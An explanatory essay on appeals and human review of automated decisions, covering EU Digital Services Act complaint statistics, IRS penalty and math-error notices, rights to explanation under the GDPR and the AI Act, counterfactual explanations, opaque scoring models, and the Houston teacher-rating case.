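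Reviewers may be more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in pictures of jumbled objects. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did. Reading a tax file is a different task, but an official who almost never finds an error could easily stop looking for one.

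Reviewers on appeal may also have the power to decide afresh, as the Australian tribunal members did when they rejected averaged incomes.

But many reviewers defer to the first decision, either because the law requires it or out of habit. Suppose a reviewer thinks it somewhat more likely than not that a hospital stay caused a late tax return. She would cancel the penalty if she were deciding the case afresh, but if the rules let her overturn only clear mistakes, she would leave it in place even though she agreed with the taxpayer. A heavy workload has a similar effect, because confirming a result usually takes less time than investigating it.

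The reviewer's employer can also discourage finding errors. The Board of Veterans' Appeals decides disputes over benefits for US military veterans. For nearly 15 years, its staff lawyers checked a random 5 percent of judges' draft decisions and sent the judge a memo if they found a legal error. Daniel Ho and colleagues examined nearly 600,000 cases in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (2019) and found that the checks had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed to a court or how often the court reversed the Board.

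Ho and colleagues blame the way the Board measured accuracy. The same checks produced its performance figure, so finding more errors would have made the Board look worse. An agency that counted every successful appeal against its own accuracy target would give its reviewers the same incentive to find few errors. The Board's case differs from review of automated decisions because human judges made the decisions, and the lawyers read the drafts before the Board issued them. But the cases were chosen at random, so this is some of the best evidence that an internal check can run for years and correct very little.

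### Complaints to online platforms

The largest body of data on reviews that people request comes from the EU's Digital Services Act. The Act lets users challenge a platform's decision to remove a post, suspend an account or leave up something they reported. They can complain to the platform, take the dispute to a certified independent body, or go to court. Software makes many of the original decisions and human moderators make others, and the published totals combine the two.

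In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users challenged 165 million content moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems, and the platforms reversed 30 percent of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an analysis on a personal website, gives more detailed figures, totaled from the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025.

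| Service, July to December 2025 | Complaints, in millions | Reversed, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 | 11.8% |
| All services that reported outcomes | 45.3 | 39.1% |

Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not report the outcomes. The overall rate would be about 28 percent if it had rejected them all and about 56 percent if it had upheld them all.

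The platforms changed about 17.7 million decisions in six months because of complaints. Most of those decisions would probably have stood otherwise, but overturn rates are a poor measure of reviewers' performance.

Reversal rates don't show whether reviewers can tell wrong decisions from right ones. For example, two platforms might each receive complaints about 1,000 decisions, half of them wrong. Reviewers at the first platform reverse 375 of the wrong decisions and 25 of the right ones. Reviewers at the second reverse 200 of each, which they could do by choosing cases at random. Both platforms would report a reversal rate of 40 percent.

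YouTube's low rate could therefore mean that its first decisions are accurate, that its reviewers are strict, or that it receives many hopeless complaints. According to the same analysis, YouTube suspended about 1.5 million users for repeatedly making "manifestly unfounded" complaints. Online shops may have high rates because sellers, like doctors who appeal refused treatments in Medicare Advantage, can supply missing documents.

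It is also unclear how much of the review is done by people. The Act forbids platforms to decide complaints by automated means alone, but an employee could supervise a second program that decides them and read few of the cases. In the European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026), a member asked the Commission how it enforces this ban.

In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain why they were appealing or add evidence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Yet the large social networks generally reversed 30 to 46 percent of the decisions that users challenged. If the Commission was right, Meta's reviewers must have reversed many decisions after seeing only what was already on the platform.

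This is plausible for a post, because the evidence is usually the post itself and the first check may have been an automated guess. A tax reviewer who rechecks the same dates and payments has much less to find.

On November 30, 2026, the Commission bound Meta, which owns both networks, to commitments the company had made. Within four months, Meta must give users a text box for their explanation and let them attach up to three files.

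### Disputes before independent bodies

Very few users take a dispute beyond the platform's internal complaint system. The large platforms reported 14,989 disputes before independent bodies in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints with a known outcome. The bodies decided 7,770 of these disputes and ruled against the platform in 85.5 percent of them. But the latest official figure, from the Commission, is that the bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025.

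The 85.5 percent probably overstates how often independent reviewers found a decision to be wrong, because a user can win without any review. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body for social media, may decide for the user by default if a platform does not send the disputed content within 30 days. It did so in 7,378 of 10,285 decisions (72 percent) between April 2025 and March 2026.

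It examined the content in the other 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 59 percent of them. Counting the default decisions would raise the figure to 88 percent.

| Type of dispute, after review of the content | Decisions | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| The platform removed the user's post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform suspended the user's account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| The platform left up a post that someone had reported | More than 2,100 | 63% |

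The independent reviewers mostly agreed with the platform about suspensions, the decisions most like a computed penalty. But the Appeals Centre had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, so the cases in which platforms sent it the content may be unusual. Most of the 2,907 reviews concerned posts the platform had left up, and campaign groups had submitted more than 1,000 of them, often to document hate speech. The overall rate of 59 percent therefore provides little information about users whom a platform had wrongly punished.

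Another body, User Rights in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of concluded cases. The rate was 72.1 percent in cases where it reviewed the substance, according to Eder, Russo and colleagues in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. Two of the five authors work for User Rights, so they have an interest in showing that such bodies are useful. They nonetheless disclose that, among disputes over restricted content where User Rights expected to receive the content, it decided 66 percent without enough information for a full review.

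Even a correct ruling may not help the user, because platforms must consider the bodies' rulings in good faith but don't have to follow them. At TikTok, almost 90 percent of the content in User Rights' cases ended up treated as the body had recommended, compared with about 13 percent at Meta's platforms. In one case, Facebook removed an artistic nude by a photographer in Czechia, although the photographer had blurred it as the rules required. The Appeals Centre ruled in the photographer's favour, and Meta did restore the picture in March 2026, about three months after the complaint.

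Platforms sometimes correct their own decisions when they face an outside ruling. In 35.8 percent of User Rights' completed cases, the platform changed its decision at the start of the proceedings, much as London authorities often concede before a tribunal hearing. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2 percent at another. *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an outside study that the Commission published in November 2026, concluded that the system works but needs better cooperation between the bodies and the platforms.

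### Features with evidence behind them

The evidence is strongest for giving reviewers access to the record. The child-welfare screeners resisted wrong scores when they could consult other information, and the Appeals Centre could not properly review most disputes because it had not seen the content. Letting appellants add facts should also help, because it gives reviewers more information. Neither case was a controlled test of appeals, but reviewers cannot correct an error without information that reveals it.

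Some experimental evidence supports independent review. In 2018 and 2019, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran a laboratory game in which participants moderated content, with and without an outside body that could overrule them. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that the outside body made the moderators' decisions more accurate. The experiment therefore tested whether the prospect of review improves first decisions, not whether independent reviewers judge cases better than internal ones.

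It also tested a different system from the one the EU adopted. In the game, outside rulings were binding and users paid a fee, which the platform refunded if they won. In the EU, the rulings are not binding, and all eleven certified bodies are free to users. Sullivan and colleagues argue that this encourages quantity over quality. They write from experience with a working group of platforms, which pay the bodies' costs, but their argument is reasonable. The platform pays whether it wins or loses, and users choose the body, so even a body independent of the platform may attract more business by often ruling for users.

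The best evidence for fresh review concerns when people see the machine's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some versions of the system made people think first, for example by having them choose before they saw the advice. These versions reduced reliance on wrong advice more than showing the advice with an explanation did, but didn't eliminate it. A reviewer could similarly write down her own answer before she looks at the computed one. No one seems to have tested whether this works in administrative appeals, or whether a legal duty to decide afresh has the same effect.

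According to earlier studies discussed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, complex tasks and time pressure may make people rely too heavily on software. Those studies support limiting reviewers' caseloads, but they don't show whether a reviewer needs ten minutes or 40 for an appeal.

Most appeal rules give accountability less weight than the evidence supports. *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that people who expect to answer for their decisions examine them more thoroughly and consider more information. But making reviewers answer for the wrong thing can cause problems, as the veterans' board shows. Reviewers should probably have to explain individual rulings to someone outside the agency and have no target for how many decisions they confirm.

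Other features that regulators want, such as reviewers who understand the software, are mostly recommendations so far. Nobody appears to have tested them, separately or together, on appeals from computed decisions.

### A randomised trial of appeals

An agency could test these features on its own appeals. It would first need a trustworthy answer for each case. A panel of experts could investigate every appeal in the trial fully, speak to the appellant, and reach a conclusion without seeing the reviewer's ruling. The agency would then decide by lot

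- whether an employee or an outsider reviews the appeal,
- whether the reviewer sees the computed result before or after writing down her own,
- whether she has ten minutes or 40, and
- whether she can speak to the appellant.

The agency would count how many wrong penalties and how many correct ones each group of reviewers cancelled. It would need both numbers because a reviewer who cancelled every penalty would correct every error. It would count cases separately if the experts disagreed with each other about them.

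Suppose employees recognise 60 percent of wrong penalties and outsiders recognise 70 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, the agency would need about 356 wrong penalties in each group, or 712 in total. At the invented tax authority, where about 13 percent of appealed penalties are wrong, that means about 5,300 appeals, roughly a quarter of the annual total. The same appeals could test the other three features at once, because the agency assigns each feature separately. Finding out which combinations of features work best would require more appeals.

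The agency could also give the same reviewers a random sample of penalties before it sends them out. That would directly compare prior approval with review on request, which the existing experiments do not do. The agency should cancel any penalty the panel found to be wrong, whatever the reviewer decided, so that taking part would not leave the penalised person worse off.

The experts' time would be the main expense. The veterans' board has already shown that an agency can select cases at random for years without disrupting its work.

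Europe could run a simpler test. The Commission opened an evaluation of the Digital Services Act on December 4, 2026, and aims to finish by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026). Meta has to add its text box in the meantime. It could give the box to a random half of users a few weeks early, and outside experts could recheck a sample of complaints from both halves. The Commission could then learn whether hearing from the user helps reviewers find errors or only makes them more lenient.

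## What an explanation must contain to make an appeal possible

A text box for appeals helps only people who know enough about the decision to explain their objection. Someone who knows only that the tax office wants another $660 can object to the bill, but she can't say what is wrong with it.

An explanation can help an appeal by showing the person that there is a decision she can challenge, helping her find the mistake, and giving the reviewer a specific claim to test. In the earlier example, the late taxpayer's bill comes to $660 instead of $600 if the program leaves out the offset between her two penalties.

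| What the IRS puts in the notice | What the taxpayer can notice | What a reviewer can test |
|---|---|---|
| A balance of $660 | That she owes more than she expected | Nothing in particular |
| Penalties for filing and paying late, with the dates | Any date that is wrong | Her proof of the right date |
| The unpaid tax, the months, both rates and the section of the Code | That the rates add up to 5.5 percent a month and the Code allows 5 | Whether the program applied the offset |

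None of these notices would prompt her to mention that she spent the spring in hospital. The IRS would have to tell her that it can cancel a penalty for reasonable cause, and roughly what counts as reasonable cause.

### The computation in a penalty notice

American law requires something close to the last row. Section 6751(a) of the Internal Revenue Code requires the IRS to include the name of the penalty, the section that imposes it and a computation with every penalty notice. The next subsection exempts automatically computed penalties from supervisor approval, but the text in Tax Notes' *Sec. 6751 Procedural requirements* contains no such exemption from the duty to show the computation. Taxpayers therefore get the information they need to check a penalty even if no official has reviewed it.

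This works well for a penalty that depends on dates and percentages. It is much less useful to the man who left his bank interest off his return, because the computation of his $52.80, though correct, has no bearing on whether he was negligent.

The duty is also weakly enforced. In *Groves v. Commissioner*, decided on September 16, 2026, a taxpayer argued that a tax-shelter penalty was invalid because the IRS had reduced it and then sent a notice that did not show how it computed the new amount. The U.S. Tax Court called the omission a procedural error that would invalidate the penalty only if it had harmed him, according to Mondaq's *Latest Tax Updates* (2026). Groves understood the figure because he had received the original computation and an Appeals employee had explained the reduction. The court refused to rule for him without a trial, and the rest of his case is pending.

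That seems fair to Groves. But a taxpayer who pays because she can't follow her bill will rarely reach a court, where she could prove that the missing computation harmed her. The IRS has more to lose from a missing approval than from a missing computation, since backdated approvals cost it more than $68 million in penalties.

### Sixty days to object

The IRS can also raise a person's tax without imposing a penalty. Under section 6213(b), it can correct a "mathematical or clerical error" on a return and assess the extra tax at once, without the notice of deficiency that normally lets a taxpayer go to the Tax Court before paying. These errors also include a missing or invalid Social Security number for a dependant. The IRS typically sends several million notices of these corrections a year, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *A Win for Taxpayers* (2025).

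The taxpayer has 60 days to ask the IRS to cancel the change, and she doesn't have to prove anything. If she asks in time, the IRS must cancel the assessment, and if it still seeks to collect the tax, it has to start again with a notice of deficiency. If she misses the deadline, she generally loses access to the Tax Court and has to pay before she can sue for a refund.

For this appeal, the deadline was the most important item in the notice, because a taxpayer who didn't know what was wrong could still protect her position by writing "I disagree" in time. Yet the law did not require the IRS to mention the deadline, as the accounting firm RSM points out, and some notices omitted it. The reasons given were often generic, and some notices listed several possible errors, so the taxpayer had to guess which was hers.

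Congress changed this in *Public Law 119–39* (2025), the Internal Revenue Service Math and Taxpayer Help Act. The Taxpayer Advocate Service illustrates the difference with the Recovery Rebate Credit, which people could claim if they had not received the full pandemic relief payment. The amounts in the table below are invented, and the new wording is based on that illustration and the Act, not on a notice the IRS has sent.

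| | Old notice | New notice |
|---|---|---|
| Error | "There is an error in your Recovery Rebate Credit" | Line 30 of Form 1040: IRS records show that you already received the full amount. The notice also gives the type of error and the section of the Code |
| Effect | The refund is $600 | The credit falls from $1,400 to $0, so the refund falls from $2,000 to $600 |
| Deadline | Sometimes missing | The exact date, in bold 14-point type beside the address on page 1 |
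| Other possible errors | Sometimes a list | Only errors that apply to this return |

Suppose the payment went to a bank account the taxpayer had closed. She could not have known from the old notice whether the problem was her income, her Social Security number or an earlier payment. The new notice explains that the IRS believes it has paid her, so she can ask when and to which account, and the reviewer can trace the payment.

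The official text of the IRS Math and Taxpayer Help Act records the president's approval on November 25, 2025, and applies to notices sent more than 12 months after enactment. The new rules therefore cover notices sent from November 26, 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *IRS Math and Taxpayer Help Act Aims to Modernize IRS Error Notices* instead gives December 1, 2025, as the signing date and December 1, 2026, as the starting date.

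The Act also lets taxpayers ask for cancellation online, by telephone or in person as well as in writing. If the IRS agrees, it must send another itemised computation. But the Act doesn't specify what happens if a notice doesn't meet its requirements. Insightful Accountant's *New Law Mandates Detailed IRS Error Notices* reports that Nina Olson, a former National Taxpayer Advocate, has asked how anyone will hold the IRS accountable if it sends defective notices or refuses to cancel an assessment without issuing a notice of deficiency. After *Groves*, the IRS could argue that an omission matters only if it harmed the taxpayer. That should be harder to argue when the notice omits the deadline, because the harm is easy to see. The Taxpayer Advocate Service still lists better math error notices among its objectives for fiscal 2027.

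### A credit score and a €10 phone contract

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, someone subject to an automated decision of the kind Article 22 covers has a right to an explanation containing "meaningful information about the logic involved", but they have to ask for it. The EU's Court of Justice decided what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on February 27, 2025.

A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because software at the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. An Austrian court held that the agency had not given her meaningful information about how it reached the rating. When she tried to enforce that ruling, another Austrian court asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to disclose.

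The Court held that the agency must explain, concisely and in a form she can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to obtain the result. She must be able to tell which of her data the agency used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because she could not make sense of either. The agency can't refuse on the grounds that its system is too complicated to explain. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

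Like SCHUFA, Dun & Bradstreet regarded its method as a trade secret. The Court held that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's personal data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that EU law does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally refused access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

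This division of labour is sensible because the woman gets a summary she can use, and someone with the formula can check whether it is accurate. But the company writes the summary, and nobody compares it with the formula unless there is a dispute. A plausible but misleading summary would probably never lead to one. The Houston teachers might have done better under this rule than they did against a flat claim of trade secrecy, although a judge could still have denied them access to the source code.

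Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for decisions in which a person takes part. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain "high-risk" systems listed in the Act, including many used for credit, hiring and public benefits. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, the organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide one. It would not normally apply to a penalty like the late taxpayer's, because the Act is not meant for software that only follows rules written by people.

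It is unclear when the right to an explanation under Article 86 takes effect. The article was due to apply from August 2, 2026, the Act's general application date. In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, with those for listed systems delayed until December 2, 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the right may already apply legally. But an organisation could argue that it can't owe an explanation about a high-risk system before the rules for such systems apply.

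### The smallest change that alters the result

Computer scientists call the kind of statement the Court suggested a *counterfactual explanation*. It gives the smallest change in the facts that would have changed the result. Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed it in 2017, partly to help people contest decisions. Most people can understand such an explanation, and a company can produce one by trying different inputs, without publishing its model.

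Finding one is a minimisation problem. Let x be the facts the program used, f(x) its decision, and d(x, x′) a measure of how far another set of facts, x′, is from the real one. Then:

find the x′ that minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) use essentially this definition in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, but note that most programs search by rules of thumb and find a close alternative, which may not be the closest.

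As an invented example, suppose a phone company accepts customers who score at least 55 points:

score = 2 × monthly income in hundreds of euros + 5 × years at current address − 20 × missed payments

An applicant earns €2,000 a month, has lived at her address for three years and has one missed payment on record. She scores 40 + 15 − 20 = 35, which is 20 points short of the required 55. Each of the changes below would bring her to exactly 55, but which one is smallest depends on how the company measures distance. Measure A counts €500 of income, a year at an address and a missed payment as one unit each. Measure B counts €1,000 of income as one unit, a year at an address as one and a missed payment as two.

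| Change | Distance under A | Distance under B |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €3,000 instead of €2,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Seven years at the address instead of three | 4 | 4 |
| No missed payment instead of one | 1 | 2 |

Combining the changes doesn't produce a smaller distance under either measure. A company that uses measure A would therefore tell her that it would have accepted her without the missed payment. A company that uses measure B would tell her that it would have accepted her if she had earned €1,000 more.

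Suppose the missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name. Under explanation A, she learns about the missed payment and can complain. Under explanation B, she learns that she ought to earn more and may well conclude that the refusal was correct. Both explanations are true and meet the definition.

### Advice for next time and grounds for an appeal

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that a single counterfactual explanation can't be expected to serve both *recourse* and *contestability*, which are different purposes. Recourse means helping someone get a better decision next time. They define contestability as giving the person information they can use to demand that the organisation revoke the decision it has already made.

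For recourse, a useful explanation concerns something the applicant can change, and it assumes that the model was right. Grounds for an appeal often concern facts that nobody can easily change, such as race or age, or information that was false. A tool built for recourse might leave out a missed payment because the applicant can't change the past, even if the record of that payment is wrong.

Someone who suspects discrimination may need many counterfactuals. Huang and Grote imagine a rejected job applicant. The smallest change that would have got him the job is one more year of experience, but he would also have got it if he had been white. They think he should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race even though it doesn't describe the smallest change. This seems right, because the company's choice of how to measure the size of a change should not decide whether he has a case.

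A model can also favour white men while treating white applicants overall, and men overall, no better than others, so one would have to test the combinations too. Two characteristics, each with one alternative, give three combinations to test, and ten give 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023.

A company choosing among several true explanations has a motive to give one that is useless in an appeal. It could tell Kenji only about the year of experience without lying to him.

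Even the right counterfactual may leave much to prove. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests, and a discrimination lawsuit followed. His case required that a better test result would have got him an interview, but someone also had to show that his illness explained his answers and had little to do with how he would do the job. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the last point, but another applicant with the same score and the same explanation might have had none.

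People often lack the expert knowledge they need to use an explanation in an appeal. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and that he would not be if he ate meat. The pattern is reasonable, since vegan diets often contain less iron. However, this patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which people tend to have too much iron. The explanation gives him enough to rebut the prediction if he knows about iron, anaemia and his own disease.

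For a plain mistake in the data, Huang and Grote recommend the much simpler step of showing the person the record and asking whether it is correct. A bank that has recorded the wrong debts for a mortgage applicant, for example, can show her the debts it has on file. A counterfactual would reveal the mistake only if it happened to concern her debts and gave a figure that she knew she had already met.

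### Explaining a result and justifying it

These examples depend on the difference between explaining a decision and justifying it, which ordinary speech blurs. To *explain* a decision is to describe how the program arrived at it, while to *justify* it is to give reasons why it is right, or at least lawful. When an official writes that she refused an application because a certificate was missing, she usually does both, because her actual reason is also a legal ground for refusal. With software, how the program reached a decision can have nothing to do with the reasons that would justify it.

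For example, the IRS could truthfully tell the late taxpayer that the program without the offset would have charged her $440 instead of $660 if she had filed and paid by June 14. Both figures are wrong, since the law sets $400 and $600, but she could not discover the error from the comparison. The itemised computation would let her find it by checking each rate against the statute. Similarly, the Australian government could have accurately explained a Robodebt debt by writing that it had divided a man's yearly income by 26, and the debt would still have been unlawful.

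Huang and Grote use "justification" for the broader question of whether an organisation should use a model at all. In their view, experts should answer it by testing the model's reliability and fairness, and the burden of proof falls on the organisation. Someone contesting a decision about her has to find the error herself, and may have good grounds even if the model is accurate on average. She therefore needs an explanation of her own case even when test results for the whole population are published, though that explanation can't show that the model should be used.

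Freiesleben and his co-authors prove that a counterfactual can reveal a mistake in one of two similar cases without showing which. Suppose an applicant scores 54, one point below the phone company's threshold, and learns that she would have been accepted with €50 more in income. She objects that two people so alike should get the same answer. If she is right, the company has made a mistake about at least one of them. But the mistake may have been accepting the slightly richer applicant, in which case the company was right to refuse her.

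Her objection may also be mistaken, because the law sometimes sets strict cutoffs. A lender can refuse a 17-year-old and accept an 18-year-old who is otherwise identical.

They reach a similar result for LIME, a method that estimates how much each fact raised or lowered the result in cases like the one under review. If LIME shows that asking for a *larger* loan improved an applicant's chances, that suspicious finding proves only that some of the model's estimates for cases like hers are wrong. Most models have such errors, and they may not have changed her result.

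Huang and Grote disagree with Freiesleben and colleagues partly about how much an explanation has to prove. Huang and Grote ask only that it show a serious possibility of error, so that someone reviews the case. Freiesleben and colleagues want it to give grounds for overturning the decision. A counterfactual can meet the lower standard and fail the higher one. Where people can get a review simply by asking, as with a math error notice, they don't have to show a possible error first, so an explanation is useful only to the extent that it helps them and the reviewer find the mistake.

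### Evidence that can reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should lead an organisation to change a decision by its own standards.

- **A wrong fact.** The applicant shows that the missed payment isn't hers. Without it the same formula gives her 55 points, so the company has to accept her or admit that it doesn't trust its own formula.
- **A fact the model never considered.** A student whom software accuses of cheating produces dated drafts and the version history of her essay.
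- **Disagreement between equally good models.** When a company fits a model to data, some of its choices are arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start the process. Other choices would have produced models that are just as accurate overall but treat particular people differently.

The third is less familiar, and the argument for it is short. Suppose the company fits 100 such models, and 70 refuse an applicant and 30 accept her. If she should be refused on the facts the models use, 30 of the models are wrong about her. If she should be accepted, 70 are. Either way, at least 30 percent of the models the company might have ended up with are wrong about her:

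chance of picking a model that gets her wrong ≥ the smaller of the two shares

The 30 percent describes how the company chooses a model, not the chance that this refusal was wrong. It also depends on her data being correct and on the company having no reason to prefer the model it chose. A reviewer could reasonably look closely at her case because of such a split and still uphold the refusal. If 99 of the models had agreed, she would have a much weaker argument on this ground.

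To help people find the first kind of evidence, Freiesleben and colleagues propose that organisations disclose the facts they used about a person and let her try others in the model. Huang and Grote also want people to choose their own questions, so that the company can't pick the answer that suits it. The applicant could enter "no missed payments" and see that she would have been accepted. When the formula is published, people can already do this as often as they like. The late taxpayer, for example, can recalculate her penalty with different dates.

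If a model is secret, the number of questions each person can ask about it has to be limited. With enough questions, an outsider could reconstruct the model or work out private information about other people, and some applicants would use what they learned to manipulate their scores. But a limit makes it more important to ask the right questions, and Behm might not have thought to ask about the personality test. Huang and Grote therefore suggest that case workers who know the system and the law should help people choose their questions. This would make explanations much more expensive than their supporters hoped, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable.

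Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some rights to all three kinds of evidence. The Court's ruling on Dun & Bradstreet supports this for the facts an organisation used. The ruling falls far short of giving people a right to make a company fit 99 other models.

### What experiments have measured

Better notices can lead more people to act. For *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits* (2015), Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli worked with the IRS to send different versions of a letter to 35,050 people who had not claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, even after a first notice. Simpler letters, and letters that displayed the amount more prominently, led substantially more people to claim. Claiming a credit is easier than contesting a decision, but the result supports putting the deadline and the amount where people will see them.

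In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Mireia Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 people about hypothetical automated loan decisions. Participants who received explanations rated the information they got as fairer, and those who could contest the decision rated the procedure as fairer. The study measured opinions, so it can't show whether explanations help people correct mistakes.

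The Act on math error notices also requires a trial. By May 2027, the IRS must start sending a statistically significant share of these notices by certified or registered mail, and it must report to Congress on how taxpayers respond and how much tax it cancels. Since every notice now has to be specific, the trial will test delivery more than wording.

A trial of different notice wordings would have to count corrected errors, because a persuasive explanation can discourage people with a good case from appealing. At the invented tax authority, 10 percent of the 30,000 wrongly penalised people appeal and 60 percent of those win, so the authority corrects 1,800 errors. If a more specific notice raised those rates to 15 and 70 percent, it would correct 3,150. If a fluent but unhelpful notice convinced some of these people that the penalty was right, so that only 7 percent appealed and 60 percent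 of those still won, it would correct 1,260. People surveyed might still rate the fluent notice as fairer.

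## Where human review works poorly for opaque models

A misleading notice about a late tax return does limited harm, because anyone with the statute and a calculator can check the penalty. If an opaque model made the decision, neither the person affected nor the reviewer can check it this way.

### Two reviewers

Suppose a clerk typed the wrong date into the late taxpayer's file, so her bill is $800 instead of $600. The reviewer starts with the file, which shows $4,000 unpaid and due on April 15, and a return and payment received on July 16. Four months at 5 percent comes to $800, so the program calculated correctly. But the stamp on the return and the taxpayer's bank statement both show July 10. Using that date, the reviewer gets three months and $600, and knows that the wrong date explains the whole difference.

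A second reviewer works for a benefit agency that suspends payments when a learned model gives a claimant a fraud score of 80 or more. A man has scored 83. His file lists the 40 facts the model used, and she can check each of them. She finds that the file records three changes of address in the past year, when he moved only twice. If she can rerun the model with the correction and it returns 76, she can restore his payments. If it returns 82, she has corrected the file but still doesn't know why those facts produce such a high score, or whether they should.

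Good test results for the model would not settle his case either. Suppose the agency has found that 40 percent of claimants who score between 80 and 85 have committed fraud. That is a strong reason to investigate them, but 60 of every 100 are innocent, and their scores fall in the same range as those of the guilty. The reviewer needs evidence about this man, such as his bank statements, and she could judge that evidence without knowing his score.

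Some people can't find out whether correcting a fact would change their score. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported in 2017 on Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with an almost spotless prison record. A parole board denied him parole after COMPAS, the program in the Loomis case, rated him a high risk. Rodríguez discovered that staff had answered a COMPAS question about him wrongly, but he couldn't show that the answer had made a difference because the company that makes COMPAS kept the weights secret.

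### Secrecy, complexity and change

Lord Sales (2024), in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, draws on the researcher Jenna Burrell to distinguish three reasons a system may be opaque. Its owner may conceal how it works to protect intellectual property. The system may be open but written in code that most people can't read. Or it may be too complex for anyone to follow, including the engineers who built it. A fourth obstacle is that the model may have changed since the decision, so that nobody can reproduce the result.

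| Obstacle | Remedy that fits | What the remedy leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Disclosure, if necessary only to a court and experts who must keep it confidential | The disclosed model may still be too complex |
| Unreadable code | An expert who can explain it | The cost, which can exceed the sum in dispute |
| Complexity | A simpler model, or a decision that does not depend on the score | Some tasks may have no simple model that works well |
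| A model that has changed | A stored copy of the version used, with the inputs and settings | A reproduced result may still be wrong |

Disclosure can help a lot where secrecy is the main problem. In Arkansas, a program cut the hours of home care that some disabled people received, and Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer, took the state to court. Colin Lecher reported for *The Verge* in 2018 that an examination of the program showed the company that installed it had mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy. The people affected could not have found this in their own files, because the answers about their health were correct.

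Storing the old version of a *large language model*, a learned model that produces text, may not be enough to make its decisions repeatable. Such models normally choose their words partly at random. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab turned that randomness off and gave one model the same request 1,000 times. They still got 80 different texts, because the server grouped its calculations differently depending on how busy it was. After they changed the software to prevent this, all 1,000 texts were identical. An agency could therefore make its decisions repeatable, though the model would run more slowly, but it has to arrange this before the first appeal arrives. If it rents the model from a company that later withdraws it, it can no longer repeat the decisions.

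Sales, who sits on the UK Supreme Court, expects opaque systems to change how British courts work. In judicial review, judges normally hear no witnesses and rarely admit experts or order disclosure. He thinks they may have to start hearing witnesses, and admit experts and order disclosure more often. If a public authority can't explain how its system contributed to a decision, courts may have to presume that the decision was unlawful and send it back to a human official. He made this proposal in a conference paper, so it isn't binding. It would help the man with a score of 83, because the agency would have to explain the score or decide without it.

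### The Houston teachers

EVAAS, the program that rated Houston's teachers, was secret and complex. It compared the progress of a teacher's students in standardised tests with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in that difference. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five groups. If the standard error were 1.5 points, a teacher whose class fell 3.1 points short of the average would get −2.07 and be placed in the lowest group, but a shortfall of 2.9 points would give −1.93, which is above the cutoff.

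The Houston Independent School District wanted to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. According to the court, nine teachers joined their union in suing the district. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to throw out their claim that the district was denying them due process.

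Smith began with the rule that a teacher facing dismissal must be told the reason in enough detail to show any error in it. The district admitted that teachers could not reproduce their scores. It did not check the scores itself or pay anyone else to do so, and the software company would not show it the code. Even the teachers' expert, who had far more access than a teacher would, could not reproduce the scores.

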